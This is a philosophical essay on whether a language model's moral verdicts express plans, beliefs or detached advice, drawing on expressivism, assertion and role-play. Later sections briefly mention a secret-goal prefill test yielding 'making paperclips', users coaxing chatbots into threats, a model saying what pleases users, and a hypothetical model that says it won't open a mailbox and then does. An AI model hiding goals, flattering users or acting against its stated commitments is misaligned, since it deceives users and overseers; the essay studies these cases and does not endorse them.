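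Most internalists make exceptions. In a case Alfred Mele described in 1996, a woman has looked after her ailing uncle for years because she believes she is morally required to. Then her husband and children die in a plane crash, and she falls into a deep depression. She still seems to believe she ought to help her uncle, but she has no motivation to do it, a condition philosophers call listlessness. An internalist who allowed no exceptions would have to say she had lost her moral belief, which is hard to accept.

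Smith defends a conditional internalism, on which a person who judges that it is right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for a depressed person who makes the judgment but lacks the motivation, because depression can make someone practically irrational. But the claim would be empty if practical rationality were defined as being motivated by one's judgments, and it is difficult to define it another way.

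Conditional internalism makes it easier to credit Mele's woman with a moral belief than to credit an unmotivated model with one. We interpret her belief in light of the years when it motivated her, but a model whose verdicts had never influenced its conduct would have no such history. Some internalists loosen the requirement further, so that moral words need only be connected with motivation in the speaker's community as a whole. On this view, Victor makes moral judgments because most of the people he learned the words from are, unlike him, motivated by their moral judgments. A model might qualify in the same way, if learning its moral words from a community is enough to make it a member.

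### Advice from a point of view the speaker doesn't share

A speaker can also be unmoved by her verdict because she isn't speaking for herself. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such verdicts detached statements. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, discusses the example of an Orthodox Jew who knows little about Rabbinical law and asks a Catholic friend, an expert on it, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both know that the friend isn't saying what he himself thinks ought to be done.

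This differs from a plain report. *Legal Statements*, which discusses the same distinction in law, notes that somebody who says "you cannot park here" purely as a description doesn't mean to guide the hearer, whereas the Catholic does mean to guide his friend. He also has to apply the law to the friend's situation, which perhaps no rabbi has discussed, and his answer could be right even if most Orthodox Jews would get it wrong. Advisers usually speak this way. A user who describes a quarrel with her sister and asks a model what to do wants an answer about that quarrel, which no survey has covered. The detached reading therefore fits a model's advice better than the report reading does. On the detached reading, a model could also depart from majority opinion without expressing any plan of its own.

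In *Detached Statements*, McBride proposes that such statements are conditionals in which "ought" governs the whole sentence. Roughly, the Catholic is saying that it ought to be the case that, if his friend holds to Orthodox Judaism, the friend does such and such. The Catholic can sincerely accept this without accepting Rabbinical law.

*Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* argues that Raz's supposed examples of detached statements fail, and contrasts his view with Hare's test. By that test, an "ought" is moral only if it would be paradoxical for the speaker to use it while denying that she endorses it. The Catholic can deny endorsing his "ought" without paradox, so it wouldn't be moral.

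Applying the idea to chatbots raises a further problem. The two friends agree about whose religion they are discussing, but a user who asks a model "what should I do?" usually hasn't named any point of view. She may well think that the model is telling her what it holds to be right. Anyone who favors the detached reading has to say whose outlook the model speaks from, and "ordinary morality" is a vague answer where ordinary people disagree.

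### How odd it is to deny the attitude

"It's raining but I don't believe it's raining" sounds odd, even though both halves could be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox and usually explain it by saying that an assertion expresses the speaker's belief. Expressivists often claim that moral sentences express attitudes in the same way. If so, "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound just as odd. Jack Woods argued in 2014 that it doesn't, and that this counts against expressivism.

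Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, put the question to English speakers recruited online. A preliminary study found no significant difference between Moore's paradox with "wrong" and with the non-moral word "common". In each of the three main studies that followed, participants read 16 sentences and said whether each made sense. Each sentence called an act wrong and then denied that someone had a particular attitude to it. That person was either the speaker or a third person such as Ann, and the attitude was either thinking the act wrong or disapproving of it. The acts were murder, volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified "what she did", so that participants' own moral opinions wouldn't drive their answers.

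The percentages below convert the researchers' regression estimates into the approximate chance that a typical participant accepted "wrong, but I don't disapprove".

| Study | Words added to the sentences | Participants analyzed | Accepted "wrong, but I don't disapprove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 48 of 80 | About 54%, not statistically different from chance |
| 2 | "under any circumstance" | 53 of 100 | About 18% |
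| 3 | "that's my opinion" | 54 of 60 | About 15% |

In every study, participants accepted sentences about the speaker significantly less often than sentences about a third person. This held for both "think" and "disapprove", but the gap was smaller for "disapprove". So it sounds odd to call an act wrong and deny disapproving of it, but not as odd as Moore's paradox.

The comparison with Moore's paradox is less reliable than it looks. The researchers kept only participants who rejected at least half of the first-person "think" sentences and accepted at least half of the third-person ones, so everyone in the sample had some sense that Moore's paradox is odd. They set no such condition for "disapprove", which would exaggerate the difference between "think" and "disapprove".

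Study 3 bears most directly on the report reading. Adding "that's my opinion" makes it hard to read "wrong" as "what people call wrong", and the gap between the speaker and a third person for "disapprove" was significantly wider than in Study 1. The gap was not significantly wider in Study 2, which suggests that "under any circumstance" made the sentences sound worse whoever they were about. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén conclude that some people accept the plain sentence because they read "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense. Woods had objected that "delicious" can also express other people's tastes, but "Broccoli is delicious but I don't like it" still sounds bad. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén reply that "wrong" is more easily used this way. For example, "Around here, eating pork is wrong" sounds natural as a remark about local opinion, while "Around here, pork is delicious" doesn't.

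When a model says only "it's wrong", then, ordinary English seems to leave the report reading open. If the model adds that this is its own opinion, hearers will tend to infer that it disapproves, and they may be baffled if it then says that, as an AI, it disapproves of nothing. This is evidence about what the words convey, but it doesn't show that everyone who judges an act wrong disapproves of it. An externalist could say that Victor should avoid the odd sentence simply because it would mislead people.

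The studies tested disapproval, not plans. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén think it fairly clear that a person can say "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it". That would be awkward for a theory that equates calling murder wrong with planning not to commit it. Gibbard's account is more complicated. He explains wrongness through guilt and resentment, and leaves open whether a person who judges an act wrong must also plan, all things considered, not to do it. A better test of his view would be "Murder is wrong, but it would make no sense for me to feel guilty about it or for anyone to resent it", which does sound odd.

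### Judgment without feeling

Disapproval can be a feeling or an unemotional policy of opposing something. Sentimentalists, who follow David Hume, think moral judgment depends on feelings. Emotivists, for instance, hold that the main function of "wrong" is to express an emotion, so a speaker without that emotion uses the word insincerely. Others require only a disposition, such as a tendency to feel anger or shame at snooping, which a person can have even while thinking about something else.

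On either version, a system that can't feel anything has no sentiment for its verdict to express. It might sort acts as people with feelings do, but a sentimentalist would say it was following their sentiments without having any, much as the blind woman follows the colors that other people see. Giving such a system a motive wouldn't change this, because a model that reliably declined to open private mail but felt nothing about it would be obeying a rule.

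A plan-based view needn't require feeling, since a system without experiences could have a state that settles what to do and guides its conduct. Such a state is enough for judging that reading the letter is the thing not to do. Judging that reading it is morally wrong may require more, because for Gibbard this is also a judgment about when guilt and resentment are warranted.

A model that feels nothing might still make such a judgment. Gibbard's plans already cover remote situations, such as being Brutus, so the model might plan to feel guilty in the case of being a person who has read a friend's letter. This plan could affect its conduct, for instance by leading it to tell one user that she has something to apologize for and another that he is being too hard on himself. The model might even apply the resentment half of the account to its own acts, by planning to feel resentment in the case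 of being a user it has deceived. But a plan to feel guilt over its own deception would have no effect, because the model would have no feeling for the plan to guide. The example of the blind woman also raises doubt about whether something that has never felt guilt knows what it is planning to feel. On Gibbard's view, then, a model without feelings clearly could think that an act is not to be done, but it is doubtful whether it could think the act morally wrong.

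Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, asks whether moral competence in a system without sentience would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. He distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognize and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. He thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, but says his group has mostly studied analytical competence.

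A language model's analytical competence alone doesn't seem to refute sentimentalism, because a sentimentalist can say that the model acquired it from text written by people who have feelings. The competence would count against a sentimentalist who thought that nobody could reliably tell right from wrong without feeling. But a sentimentalist who claims only that feeling is part of what a moral judgment is can grant that the model gets the answers right and still deny that it makes moral judgments.

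Lazar also asks whether sentimentalism would gain support if a model's moral judgments turned out to depend on circuits that work like emotions. Such a finding would help sentimentalists who define an emotion by what it does. For those who think an emotion has to be felt, it would show only that the model had something similar to an emotion.

### What people would have to accept about a machine

Frank and Klincewicz consider what these disputes mean for engineers who want to build a machine that makes moral judgments. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, the machine could be a moral microscope that detects them. They think this is far beyond present abilities, partly because we could check the machine's answers only against our own moral convictions. The more plausible project is to simulate how people make moral judgments, much as a forecasting model simulates the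 weather.

An internalist engineer would have to give the machine something that moves it to act on its judgments, which an externalist engineer can leave out. Frank and Klincewicz find it mysterious what motivation could be for an AI. They also prefer cognitivism to non-cognitivism, because sentences can carry the content of a belief, but it is hard to say how to build in the felt quality of fear or happiness. The least demanding combination is therefore cognitivism, externalism and the denial that there are mind-independent moral facts. They say this comes closest to fictionalism, the view that our moral claims are systematically mistaken but that we should keep making them because they are useful.

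Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, presents this combination as the least that users would have to accept to treat an AI's advice as genuine moral judgment. Being minimal doesn't make it more likely to be true, and Frank and Klincewicz concede that ease of implementation can't make up for a mistaken view of morality. Part of their case is also out of date. They preferred cognitivism because the AI techniques of the time largely processed symbols and sentences, but language models don't work by storing a list of sentences they believe.

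The undemanding option may also give users little reason to consult the machine. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, compare a moral adviser built without moral facts to an automated food critic, whose opinions are sophisticated but still a matter of taste. On their view, users would have no reason to prefer the adviser's opinions to their own intuitions. This seems too pessimistic if the adviser reasons well from values the user already holds, as the Catholic expert does for his friend.

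### Whether Lu's argument reaches plans

Lu separates the ethics that designers impose on an AI from what he calls AI's own ethics, and gives three conditions for the latter. The system must be capable of moral reasoning, which includes deriving the principles it should live by as well as applying those it was given. It must have moral intentionality, meaning it intends to do what is right because of principles it reached by its own reasoning. It must also be capable of moral reflection, which means revising its moral framework when it finds inconsistencies.

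Lu doesn't require consciousness, and proposes attributing the three capacities to a system when they explain its behavior better than imposed rules do. He compares this to how explanations of game-playing programs changed. Observers attributed Deep Blue's chess to brute-force search and rules supplied by people, but they credited AlphaGo with insight into Go after professionals began to study strategies it had come up with.

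Lu argues that current language models meet none of the conditions, since they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting the next token and decline harmful requests because of outside constraints. These reasons are insufficient, because we can't tell what happens inside a model just from knowing that it predicts tokens, and people also get their first principles from others. But the conditions themselves reasonably describe what owning a morality might involve.

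Lu then argues that expressivist theories based on emotions, attitudes or desires fit such an AI badly, because it could meet the three conditions without having emotions or desires. He makes a similar point about standard cognitivism, since the AI may not have beliefs in the human sense either.

Lu doesn't discuss plan expressivism, and his argument doesn't seem to apply to it. He defines a moral intention as a plan-like state that commits an agent to a future course of action for a moral reason. He distinguishes it from motivation, by which he means the desires and drives that push an agent to act. A person can intend to keep a promise she has no desire to keep. So any AI that meets his second condition already has states much like those that Gibbard says moral judgments express. Lu also mentions that a superintelligent AI explaining itself to people could present its moral claims as expressions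 of policies or commitments.

Lu could reply in two ways. First, he describes the AI's intentions as based on its moral judgments, which suggests that the judgment comes before the plan. Gibbard would answer that the judgment is itself a planning state, and Lu's three conditions don't rule this out. Second, Lu says that any attitude-like states an AI simulated would really be tokens in a pipeline. But if that were a good reason to deny that an AI has attitudes, it would be an equally good reason to deny that it has intentions, and then no AI could meet his second condition. This argument has more force against Gibbard's account of moral wrongness, because that account involves guilt and resentment, which are emotions.

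Lu's distinction also shows that "lacking motivation" can mean two things. A model might have no felt desires but still have states that guide what it does, which is all a plan requires. Or its verdicts might have no influence on what it does.

### What a model would be doing when it says "wrong"

The middle column describes a model whose verdicts don't influence its conduct, and the right-hand column describes a model that acts on its verdicts but feels nothing.

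| Theory | Verdicts don't influence conduct | Verdicts guide conduct, but no feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Hare's prescriptivism | Saying what people call "wrong" | Making a moral judgment, if it prescribes the same for everybody |
| Smith's conditional internalism | Making a moral judgment only if it is practically irrational | Possibly making a moral judgment |
| Brink's externalism | Making a moral judgment, if it believes that the act is wrong | The same |
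| Sentimentalism | Making a moral judgment only if it has the right feelings, which would normally motivate it | Following a rule, or other people's sentiments |
| Gibbard's plan expressivism | Reporting attitudes or speaking from a point of view it doesn't share | Expressing a plan about what to do, but perhaps not a judgment of moral wrongness |
| Raz on detached statements | Possibly advising from a point of view it doesn't share | The same, or speaking for itself |
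| Fictionalism | Making a claim that is strictly false but useful | The same |
| Lu's three conditions | Producing moral talk without an ethics of its own | Expressing its own ethics, if it also derives and revises its principles |

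## Whether a language model can assert or intend anything

If the wind blew some twigs into the shape of the words "snooping is wrong", nobody would have expressed a plan or reported an attitude, because nobody would have said anything. The plan, report and detached readings all assume a speaker. Some philosophers think a language model's output has no speaker behind it either.

Whether a model can assert anything and whether it can intend anything are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case, which people do to share information and coordinate with each other. A person can intend something without telling anyone. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine somebody who knows no French but says French sentences phonetically. We might doubt that the sentences mean anything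 when she says them, but we wouldn't doubt that she has beliefs and desires. Similarly, a model that couldn't assert that reading private messages is wrong might still have a plan about whether to read them, but the sentence "Reading private messages is wrong" wouldn't express that plan.

### Giving one's word and answering for it

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models can't assert. He uses "assert" to mean passing on knowledge by giving one's word. On Paul Grice's account of conversation, this works because speakers cooperate by trying to be informative, accurate, relevant and clear, given what the other person wants from the exchange. Almotahari calls the attitude behind this cooperation "discursive respect". A speaker has it if she is disposed to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what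 to say, and to speak accordingly.

Almotahari argues on moral grounds that models lack discursive respect. If two people share a project that depends on cooperation, and one respects the other as a partner, the second owes the first the same respect. Otherwise the second is free-riding on the first's effort. So if a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. He holds that they owe it none, and concludes that it has no discursive respect for them and can't make assertions.

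One could reply that the dispute is only about the word "assertion". A computer can announce a gate change over an airport loudspeaker, and passengers learn about it just as they would from an employee. Perhaps the computer makes a "quasi-assertion", which informs people as an assertion does but requires no belief or intention. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't make quasi-assertions either, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge. We may learn from a model as we learn the time from a reliable clock, which doesn't assert anything.

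The weakest premise is that users owe a model nothing. A fine-tuned model adapts its answers to what a user seems to want to know, so one could argue that it meets the definition of discursive respect and that we owe it some courtesy. Almotahari could reply that adapting an answer isn't deliberating about it, but whether a model deliberates is part of what we are trying to find out.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set a more practical test in *AI assertion*. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but they argue that people still can't sanction it. If a friend wrongly tells you that a museum is open on Mondays, you can complain and trust her less, and she has reason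 to mind. A model will apologize, but it is hard to identify anything it loses when you trust it less.

This is a plausible account of assertion, which is a social practice, but it seems less relevant to planning. No one can sanction a castaway who will never meet anyone again, but she can still judge that she wronged her brother.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which an AI system produces on behalf of people. If an airline's chatbot tells a customer that she will get a refund, the airline has arguably said so. A model's moral verdict might then express its developer's plan. This fits most moral advice poorly, because nobody at the company has considered the user's particular situation, such as a quarrel with her sister. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we can't make sense of our dealings with chatbots unless we attribute their utterances to the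 chatbots themselves. On its view, we must then either widen our notion of responsibility or conclude that chatbots don't really speak. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) takes seriously the considerations for and against chatbot assertion, and proposes a category of "proto-assertors", whose utterances fall short of full assertion.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which a model can't plausibly have. On this view, a model's "it is wrong" wouldn't even be a verdict. An obvious reply is that a model can borrow its meanings from the rest of us, much as someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms when she says "elm". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply because they don't think we can simply assume that a model defers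 to other speakers.

### Sampling and authorship

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that only an agent that can commit itself is morally responsible for anything. To commit itself, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to treat its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Someone who makes a promise, by contrast, understands what she has taken on and can later recognize if she has broken it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

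Keshet bases part of his case on how a model produces words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model asked about snooping through private messages answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 and "fine" with probability 0.1. If 1,000 users ask, about 100 will read that it is fine, although nothing about their questions called for a different answer. Keshet says this variation isn't choice. He says the same of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On his account, they produce the steps by the same statistical process and don't recognize reasons as reasons.

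Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make a model an author, but it doesn't prevent authorship either. Developers can turn the randomness off, so that the software always takes the most probable token, and we would still have to ask whether the model had a plan. If it has one, the plan would help explain why "wrong" is nine times as probable as "fine", and those probabilities are set before the random draw. Keshet himself says that the free will needed for responsibility doesn't depend on indeterminism.

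His description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict text written by people and are sampled from only after training. This is true of pre-training, but post-training often uses replies sampled from the model. Models therefore learn more in training than how to match other people's words, though this doesn't show that their replies are their own.

Keshet also claims that a model has no unified perspective from which it could endorse or disavow what it produces. This may be true, but a description of the mechanism doesn't establish it, since a description of neurons firing wouldn't include endorsement either. And his conclusion is about moral responsibility, which may require more than planning does. A four-year-old can plan to hide a cookie before we would hold her morally responsible for much.

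### Claims to truth, rightness and sincerity

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thinks that people who talk in order to understand each other implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by the norms they share, and that they mean it. They also expect that others could come to accept these claims. Monti argues that each claim depends on a relation that chatbots lack, because they have no experience of the natural world, no life among equals and no inner states to be sincere about. He concludes that they perform communication without being communicative agents, and calls them linguistic machines.

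The claim to rightness matters most for a moral verdict. When a colleague tells me that it is wrong to read my partner's messages, she is holding me to a norm she also lives under. A chatbot has no partner, so it doesn't live under that norm in the same way. That is a good reason to deny its verdict the same standing in a conversation as hers. But having no partner doesn't stop the chatbot's verdict from expressing a plan, since on Gibbard's view people plan what to do if they were Brutus, whose life they don't share.

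Monti says that speakers should vindicate a claim to sincerity by acting consistently with the states they profess. He thinks there is no equivalent for chatbots because they have no subjective states. But the test partly applies to a model with tools. If the model generates the sentence "I won't open the mailbox" and then opens it, its action doesn't match the sentence, whether or not it has an inner life.

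### Ascribing intentions on the basis of behavior

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, would question Keshet's contrast between a mind and a thermometer. They hold, roughly, that believing, wanting or intending something consists in behaving in a way that makes sense as the conduct of a rational agent with that attitude. On this view, a system's internal workings aren't directly relevant. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for a further fact about whether a model's intentions are real *to it*.

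Lederman and Mahowald use this idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). Models sometimes use a new name to refer to a new thing. The name can't have got its reference from earlier text, which is a problem for the view that a model is like a library and only passes on what people have written. If the model has intentions, they would explain how the name refers. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This modest conclusion depends on accepting that such cases are evidence of intentions if interpretationism is true.

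Goldstein and Levinstein find more promising evidence in agents that write software. These agents break a task into parts, often write out a plan, run tests and try something else when a step fails. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether such an agent has beliefs and intentions, partly because users set its goals, though it is natural to describe the agent as believing the code has a bug and intending to fix it.

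This worry is less serious for moral verdicts than for coding. When a user asks a model to fix a program, she supplies the goal, so the model's "desire" may be no more than her instruction. But if she asks it to search her partner's inbox and it declines, she hasn't supplied the goal of leaving the inbox alone, so we have to look for the source in the model's training or in the system prompt.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. If a slight change in a prompt's wording leads a model to behave very differently, it is hard to see its behavior as the pursuit of one goal. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent, in which case the agent playing chess would want to win and have no interest in poetry. Alternatively, the varied behavior might serve a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

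The second suggestion would help show that a model has desires, but it would undermine both readings of the model's verdicts. If a model produced "it's wrong" only because the user would like to hear it, that verdict would express neither a plan about private messages nor a belief about what people disapprove of.

A single verdict is also very little behavior to interpret. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that a dispositionalist, who identifies beliefs and desires with tendencies to behave, has to check whether a system's tendencies, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Before ascribing to a model a plan about reading a partner's private messages, we would want to know how it responds both to someone who has already snooped and to someone who asks for help snooping.

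Other philosophers, called representationalists, require an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Researchers have found representations in models that go beyond what the training text states. For example, one group trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But representing a board isn't planning, so a representationalist who favored the plan reading would need to find a state that represents reading the messages as something not to do, and show that this state guides what the model does.

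### Intentions without experience

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a team of philosophers and engineers could build a robot that is a moral agent even if they had no way to make it conscious. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief needn't feel like anything. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard needn't feel any longing for it. Intentions don't need a special feeling either, particularly if having an intention means having a plan.

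If Semler is right, a model's lack of feelings doesn't by itself show that it has no intentions. Monti relies partly on models' lack of subjective states, so this part of his argument would need further support. But Semler doesn't claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts, and thinks that having them may require a lot. A system might need to distinguish moral rules from conventions. A child who can do this knows that wearing pajamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting a classmate would still be wrong.

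### If nobody is speaking

If the critics are right that a model neither asserts nor intends anything, its verdict is neither a plan nor a report, but users may take it for either. A user who reads "it's wrong" and feels that somebody disapproves of her is reacting to disapproval that nobody feels. A user who treats the verdict as a sign of what most people think may learn something, provided that the model's outputs track human opinion, just as one can learn about the weather from a barometer.

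In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) suggests that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a fiction. Users can learn from them by going along with the pretense. Pretending seems harmless when a user only wants help thinking through a quarrel. It is riskier if she relies on the fictional speaker's scruples when she gives the system access to her email.

Even if there is no speaker behind a chatbot's words, they can still change how people think about morality. Monti points out that chatbots supply some of the words people use to work out what they need and want, and he worries that whoever controls a chatbot could use it to spread a particular moral vocabulary. If someone snoops on a partner, one friend might call it a betrayal, another a symptom of jealousy and a third no big deal. If millions of people consult one model and its answers always describe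 snooping in terms of "boundaries", they may all start to see the problem that way.

### An actor playing a judge

If there is a speaker, we still have to work out who it is. When an actor playing a judge says, "I sentence you to five years," the line expresses the judge's decision. If the judge adds that stealing is wrong, we learn something about the judge's morals. The actor has plans of his own, but he hasn't decided to send anyone to prison.

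In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds similarly distinguish a chatbot's simulator, which is the underlying model together with the procedure that samples words from it, from the characters it can play. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas had argued that a model trained on the writing of many people who disagree doesn't begin with any particular set of beliefs, and that the opening of a document narrows down what its imagined author believes, wants and intends.

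The comparison with an actor isn't exact, because an actor is a person with a life outside the theater. With a chatbot, Shanahan and his co-authors say, "it is role-play all the way down". *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that thinking in terms of role-play lets us use everyday psychological words "with a degree of impunity", since we can talk about what the character believes without saying that the network believes it.

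But role-play can have real effects, and when it does, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot. If bailiffs enforced the sentences of an actor playing a judge, the prisoner would still be punished. Shanahan and his co-authors make the same point about chatbots that can send email.

Plan expressivism supports this, because a planning state is one that guides conduct. If the Assistant says that it won't open the partner's mailbox, and whatever leads it to say so also keeps the system from opening the mailbox, then the character's plan is guiding conduct. Some of the intentions a character states don't guide conduct in this way. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, although nothing in the system could have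 carried out that plan.

### Whether anything else directs the actor

Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned to simulate. On this account, when developers reward a reply, the model becomes more like the sort of character who would give it. A verdict from the fine-tuned model would then normally express the Assistant's state.

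The actor playing the judge might still act for reasons of his own, such as improvising a lighter sentence because a friend is playing the defendant. The judge's views wouldn't explain that. If the Assistant is likewise a character played by a network with its own goals, the Assistant's plan will guide conduct only as long as it serves those goals. A network without goals would have none that could interfere with the plan.

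Asking a model whether it is speaking for itself or playing a role may not settle the question, because even an apparent confession can be part of a role. Marks and his co-authors describe a test in which researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the goal of a stock villain in stories about AI. Marks and his co-authors find it extremely implausible that training had given Claude this goal, and think the network was filling in what an AI with a secret would say.

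A network with no goals of its own can also switch roles. Users sometimes coax a chatbot into making threats, and Shanahan and his co-authors take this to show that the underlying model can support disagreeable characters as well as pleasant ones. The Assistant needn't have given up its plan in such a case, because another character may have taken over. We can therefore infer little from the Assistant's plan about what the system will do when it plays another character.

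### Plans that outlast a conversation

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the speaker we talk to is a virtual entity whose identity depends on a conversation's thread of memory, rather than the abstract model or any particular piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which persists even though different computers around the world run it at different times. Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the entity. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could also be said to have quasi-desires, and thinks that we will eventually have to decide whether models have real desires.

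If Chalmers is right, a plan may belong to a single conversation. A user might ask on Monday whether snooping is wrong, then open a new conversation on Tuesday and connect the model to her partner's mailbox. She would be dealing with a different interlocutor, which hasn't given her any verdict. Monday's answer would still be evidence about how the model will act on Tuesday, because the same weights (the numbers adjusted in training) produce both.

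Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish standing representations, which a model would store in its weights, from passing ones, which occur in its activity as it responds to a prompt. The same distinction applies to plans. A woman who can no longer form new memories after an injury can't keep a promise she made yesterday, but if she had always refused to read her husband's letters, she may well go on refusing. Likewise, a model without memory between conversations can't keep a promise to bring up a subject next week, unless the product saves notes for it, but its weights could still store a standing plan not to read private messages.

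A more serious difficulty is that the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a person believes something only if she can change her mind when she gets strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can change its mind within a conversation, but they allow that, on Helton's view, what it stores in its weights may not count as belief. A similar argument would apply to plans. A user might convince a model on Monday that reading a partner's messages is sometimes permissible, but in a new conversation on Tuesday it would start again from its old view. Only its developers could revise the standing plan, by retraining the model.

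If a person's principles reset every night, she would reason poorly about how to live, but we could still predict what she would do each morning from her plans. On Gibbard's theory, a plan must settle what to do and guide conduct, and a stubborn person's plans do both. A model's fixed weights therefore seem a better reason to doubt that it plans well than to deny that it has a standing plan.

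## What a trained policy would have to be like to count as a plan

In machine learning, a policy is the mapping from a system's input to the probabilities of its possible next actions. Even a system as simple as a thermostat has one. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heater on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, so its policy covers every temperature. A chess engine has a move for every legal position, including many that no game will ever reach.

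The thermostat seems to pose a problem for plan expressivism. A hyperplan assigns permitted options to every possible situation. If such an assignment were enough for having a plan, the thermostat would have a plan for cold rooms. According to plan expressivism, it would then judge that the heater ought to be on, which is absurd. A language model's policy would be no better evidence of judgment than the thermostat's.

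### Why a policy isn't yet a plan

Michael Bratman (1984) notes in *Two Faces of Intention* that "plan" is ambiguous. It can mean an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, which we can use to describe different people's states of mind. It can also mean the state of having a plan. If two friends both plan to leave a party at ten, the same structure describes them both, but each has her own state of planning. Gibbard's hyperplans are also abstract structures, since he uses them to represent what a judgment rules out. The thermostat's mapping could at most be the content of a plan, and we would still need a reason to think that the thermostat is in a state of planning.

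A policy also includes lapses. Suppose a man plans not to drive home if he is drunk, but sometimes does. His policy gives drunk driving some probability, even though his plan rules it out. He can fail to follow his plan, but no system can fail to follow its policy, because the policy covers whatever the system does. To find a plan in a model, we have to find something the model could fail to follow.

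### What intentions do

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes his own intention to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The intention fixes when he will go home, so he and his spouse can arrange to meet. It also means he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He already plans to see an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the afternoon limo and compares only a cab and a bus. If he settles on a cab at six, then at six he will normally try to take one. And he doesn't keep reconsidering whether to fly, since planning ahead would be of little use if he did.

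*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which draws on Bratman's earlier work, adds that agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed and needn't intend every side effect they expect. If no cab comes, Bratman will look for a bus. He expects the flight to burn fuel, but he wouldn't try to burn more if it used less than usual.

A thermostat doesn't settle anything in advance, and if the heater breaks, it doesn't search for another way to warm the room. A chess engine comes closer to having a plan, because it searches for ways to win and discards moves that lose. But a typical engine chooses afresh on every turn, so it isn't committed to continuing an attack it was preparing two moves ago.

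Even a person can pursue a goal without intending to achieve it. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both. Trying for both is sensible, because it improves his chances of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he hits it intentionally. But Bratman argues that he didn't intend to hit it, because he was trying just as hard to hit the other, so he would have had to intend to hit both, which he knew was impossible. A model might likewise pursue two incompatible aims without having settled on either.

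*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes chatbots as using reinforcement learning to turn a model of reward into roughly optimal choices, and finds it unclear whether this involves any commitment to specific outcomes. The doubt is reasonable, but the training method doesn't settle whether a model has such commitments. Developers could reward a model for sticking to what it has undertaken to do, and we would have to examine the trained model to see whether it does so.

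Ward and colleagues have proposed a behavioral test of intention, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies to language models. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it changes its behavior when that outcome is already guaranteed. Suppose a user says he is having a heart attack and GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. If he says that one is already on the way and GPT-4 then gives different advice, it had intended him to call one. The same method could distinguish a model that withholds a letter to protect the writer's privacy from one that merely reacts to the word "private", because only the first should stop withholding it once the writer has published it. But passing the test can't be enough for having a plan, because a thermostat also passes when it stops heating a room that sunshine has warmed.

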